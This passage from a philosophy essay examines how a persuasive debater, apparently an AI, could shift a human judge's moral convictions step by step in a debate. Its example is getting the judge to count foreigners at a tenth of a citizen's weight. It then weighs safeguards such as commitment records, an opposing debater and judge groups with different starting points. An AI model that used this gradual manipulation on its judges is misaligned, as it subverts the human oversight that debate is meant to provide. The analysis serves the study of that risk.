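All four comparisons depend on the judge's convictions, which a persuasive debater can change. Suppose the judge begins by counting every life equally, and the nationalist wants a foreigner to count for a tenth as much as a citizen. It first points out that parents may favor their own children, and argues that a country may likewise favor its citizens slightly, so that a foreigner counts as 0.9. With another example, it gets the judge to accept 0.81. If each step lowers the weight by a tenth of its current value, 22 steps bring it below 0.1, and the judge never has to consider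 the whole change at once.

Each of these steps could be a legitimate move in reflective equilibrium, which lets us revise any judgment when an argument convinces us to. Some philosophers think the method even allows a complete moral conversion. Such shifts can last, as they did in Teng and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

Constructivists face a particular difficulty here, because once the judge's values have changed, the nationalist's answer may really follow from them. Constructivists could object that the change went against values the judge had at the start, such as not wanting to be manipulated. But they would then have to explain why the earlier values count for more than the later ones.

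One safeguard is a commitment record, in which the judge writes down their convictions before the debate, compares them with their convictions afterwards, and considers the change as a whole. A large change should prompt a second look, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since someone brought up to accept slavery would also have been shocked at first by where the best arguments led.

The opponent is another safeguard because it can argue for a step back whenever the nationalist argues for a step forward. This works only if the two are about equally persuasive and the opponent notices early enough what is happening.

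Organizers could also have one group of judges start with equal weights and hear arguments for lowering them in small steps, while another group starts with a weight of a tenth and hears arguments for raising it. If the groups finish far apart, their conclusions depend more on where they started than on the arguments. Rawls conceded that the course of our reflection may affect where we end up. If the groups finish close together, the starting point probably made little difference, but they may still share a prejudice that neither debater had reason to challenge.
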